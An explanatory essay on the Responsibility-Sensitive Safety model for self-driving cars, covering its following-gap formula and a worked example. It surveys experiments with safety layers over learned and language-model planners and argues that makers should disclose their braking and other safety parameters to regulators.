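In Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, RSS starts from five common-sense rules. A driver shouldn't hit the car in front or cut in recklessly, should treat right of way as something others give, should take care where visibility is poor, and should avoid any crash that is avoidable without causing another. The rule about the car in front becomes a minimum gap:

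gap = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² ÷ 2b − v₂² ÷ 2B

The speeds of the rear and front cars are v₁ and v₂, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst, which is that the front car brakes at B while the rear car is still accelerating at a, and that the rear car then brakes at only b. (If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.)

Two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 10.25 metres while it responds and reaches 21 metres per second, so it then needs 21² ÷ 8 = 55.1 metres to stop. The front car needs 20² ÷ 16 = 25 metres. The gap must be 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

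As long as the gap is larger than the safe minimum, the rule doesn't restrict the planner. When the gap becomes too small, the car must start braking at b or harder within its response time and continue until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always follows this rule will never hit the one in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified the case where both cars travel in the same direction.

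The proof holds whatever values the maker picks, but the gap changes a great deal:

| Rear car's braking | Front car's braking | Minimum gap | Gap in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40 m | 2.0 |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22 m | 1.1 |
| 4 m/s² | Unlimited | 65 m | 3.3 |

A maker can still trade safety for efficiency through the braking figure it assumes for its own car, rather than through the planner's weights. Assuming 6 m/s² instead of 4 can nearly halve the gap to the car in front. If every car in a lane kept the shorter gap, and each was 4.5 metres long, the lane could carry about 2,700 cars an hour instead of 1,600. But if worn tyres limited a car to 4 m/s², in the worst case it would hit the car in front at about 44 km/h.

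Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a very high value for the front car's braking makes the model safer but "does not allow a normal flow of traffic", because the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. These numbers do have physical units, which makes them easier to argue about than a weight of 5/12.

### What safety layers have done in experiments

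*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) puts a safety layer over GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model. The model reads a description of the traffic and ranks three actions, such as slowing down and staying in lane. The layer then works out every position the car could reach under each action and rejects any action that leaves no safe position. If it rejects all three, the car brakes in an emergency manoeuvre.

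In one test, the researchers told the model to "drive faster" as the car approached a junction. The model's top two choices were both to move into the right-hand lane, one of them while accelerating. The layer rejected both because they would have led to a collision, and accepted the third, which was to slow down and stay in lane. This test directly shows that a layer can block a preference for speed, though the preference came from a one-line instruction.

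*SanDRA* also compares its system with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver, over 30 simulated runs on a crowded four-lane motorway. The reported distances cover only the runs that ended without a collision.

| System | Runs without a collision | Average distance | Time spent in emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 94.8 m | Not applicable |
| *SanDRA*, assuming others do the most likely thing | 73.3% | 93.7 m | 6.8% |
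| *SanDRA*, allowing for all their possible moves | 100% | 88.6 m | 7.4% |
| The same, with traffic rules added | 100% | 70.1 m | 26.9% |

Eliminating collisions reduced the distance driven by about 7%, which seems a good trade-off. Adding rules on safe following distance, needless braking and speed reduced it by another 21%, mostly because the runs tended to start with the car already too close to the one ahead. None of this is ready for the road, because GPT-4o took 5.6 seconds on average to decide, although the safety check took only 0.03 seconds.

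Safety layers have also helped end-to-end planners. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a monitor that reads a planner's internal outputs and triggers braking when a crash looks likely. In deliberately dangerous simulated scenarios, the monitor cut the collision rate of UniAD, a well-known research planner, from 63.9% to 23.7%. Constant braking might also lower the collision rate, so progress should be reported alongside it.

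*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) describes a layer that adjusts the plans of VAD, an end-to-end planner. Over 220 simulated routes, the layer reduced collisions from 8.19 to 5.62 per kilometre and raised the share of the route completed by about 16 percentage points. In a smaller test, the researchers removed the layer's check on whether the car's planned path overlapped with other vehicles. Collisions rose from 10 to 17, while the distance driven changed by less than 0.2%.

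*Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026) also found that safety and progress could improve together. The decision layer more than halved the number of scenes in which a camera-only planner crashed or went badly off course, and raised the average score from 0.92 to 0.98. A scene scores zero if either happens, and otherwise scores the car's progress relative to a human driver's. Each scene lasts only five seconds, which is too short to show whether a car would hesitate at a junction for a minute.

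There is less evidence for language-based drivers outside pure simulation. In *GuardAD* (2026), an experienced driver controlled a vehicle in a laboratory while a virtual pedestrian rushed into the lane. The human crashed in 35% of 20 trials. The researchers then checked whether DriveLM, a language-based driving model, would have ordered a stop in time, and counted a crash if not. By that count, DriveLM crashed in 65% of trials, and in 40% with a guard added, a difference of five trials.

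### Frozen cars, bad sensors and conflicting rules

All these designs are usually criticised for making cars timid, and *SAFER* (2026) gives some support to that criticism. Researchers retrained a planner that penalises predicted risk, and its collisions with pedestrians fell from 8.8 to 5.5 per 100 km and those with vehicles from 20.6 to 16.0. But the car got stuck in 11.0% of runs, up from 6.6%, and completed slightly less of each route. Its overall driving score barely changed.

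Developers can set a minimum for progress as well as a limit on harm. *Aligning Multi-Trajectory Supervision with Policy Optimization for VLA Driving* (2026) does this when training a model that combines vision, language and driving. A plan must first avoid collisions, stay on the road and make a certain amount of progress compared with a good reference plan for the same scene. The progress requirement prevents the model from improving its time to collision just by slowing down. The training program weighs progress against the remaining measures only after a plan meets all three requirements. However, if the reference plan is too aggressive, the minimum based on it will also require aggressive driving.

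RSS addresses the complaint differently, by assuming that other people will behave reasonably. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject a rule that the car may change lane only if nobody else has to adjust, because such a car would block traffic. Even so, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) acknowledges that the braking RSS prescribes can reduce comfort and fuel economy. Other drivers also tend to move into a 40-metre gap on a busy motorway, and the car then has to drop back again.

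A safety layer can't protect someone the car hasn't detected, and smaller errors can also make the car less safe. If the car in the earlier example measures the front car's speed as 22 metres per second when it is really 20, the formula gives a minimum gap more than 5 metres too short. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) tested safety layers at a junction where information about the other car arrived late. The longer the delay, the earlier the layer had to intervene, because it had to allow for everything the other car might have done in the meantime. Poor sensors therefore make a car with such a layer either less safe or slower.

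Mobileye's remedy is at least two independent sensing systems, each able to detect any object. This helps with missed objects but less with road conditions. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) finds that variation in these conditions makes it hard to guarantee safety under RSS while leaving the car enough freedom to drive. If the maker assumes ice everywhere, the car will drive very slowly even on dry roads, but if the maker assumes dry asphalt, the safety proof fails when the road is icy.

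Rules can also conflict. In the "drive faster" test, Lin and colleagues found that the third action was collision-free but not fully legal. The car was already going too fast to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly, and another rule forbade abrupt braking without good reason. The fallback was to stop the car.

Ranking safety above other constraints handles conflicts between them fairly well. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) trained a simulated toy car under a limit on acceleration and a requirement to brake for pedestrians, which clash when a pedestrian appears late. The car hit the pedestrian in 14% of runs when the two constraints were ranked equally, and in none when braking for the pedestrian was ranked above the acceleration limit. With only the acceleration limit, it hit the pedestrian in 31% of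 runs, compared with 18% for the expert driver it had learned from. In the Tempe crash, a limit meant to keep the ride smooth similarly stopped Uber's car from braking hard enough.

### Telling regulators the numbers

All of these designs depend on a few numbers that someone chose, such as a ceiling, a tolerance or a braking rate. The law rarely requires makers to disclose these numbers before approval. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want to go beyond disclosure and have regulators set the RSS parameters, because setting them means deciding what drivers may assume about one another. Mobileye adds that countries could adjust them to local expectations. Mobileye would gain if its own model became the standard, but companies rarely invite the government to set their cars' following distance.

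A milder version has wider backing. Standard 2846-2022, from the engineering body IEEE, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a safety model must consider, such as how hard the car ahead might brake. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) argues that governments and industry both need something "open, transparent, and technology-neutral" for evaluating automated driving systems. The working group included people from rival companies, and in mid-2022 its acting chair was from Waymo and its secretary from Uber (IEEE, 2022). A companion document, IEEE (2024), explains how to choose and validate values for the assumptions. In the United States, NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) listed mandatory reporting or disclosure as a regulatory option, and such a requirement could in principle cover these values.

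The standard, however, covers only assumptions about other people, whereas in the example above the gap shrank by 18 metres because of an assumption about the car's own brakes. A regulator would need to cover both kinds of assumption. IEEE's *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety* page also says, in connection with the group's recommended practice, that compliance "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system".

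Carmakers could object that a single figure means little, because the right value depends on the load, the tyres and the weather. They could then disclose how the value changes with conditions, though that would be longer and harder to check. MEMA's warning about locking in early technical assumptions also applies, particularly if regulators set the values themselves. An end-to-end system with no safety layer may have no such parameters to declare.

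A more serious worry is how the model assigns blame. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* holds whoever failed to respond as the model prescribes responsible for a crash, and proposes a "seal of safety" that would help carmakers limit their risk. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that this can blame a driver whose departure from the prescribed response helped someone. This way of assigning blame could also protect a carmaker that chose a short gap. If a regulator has accepted a 22-metre gap that assumes the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s², and that car brakes at 9 m/s², the automated car may crash into it while complying fully with the model.

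That is a good argument against treating declared parameters as a legal defence, but a weak one against declaring them. An inspector can take a fully loaded car with worn tyres to a track and find out in an afternoon whether it brakes at the declared 6 m/s², but nobody can test the weight a planner gives to progress that way.
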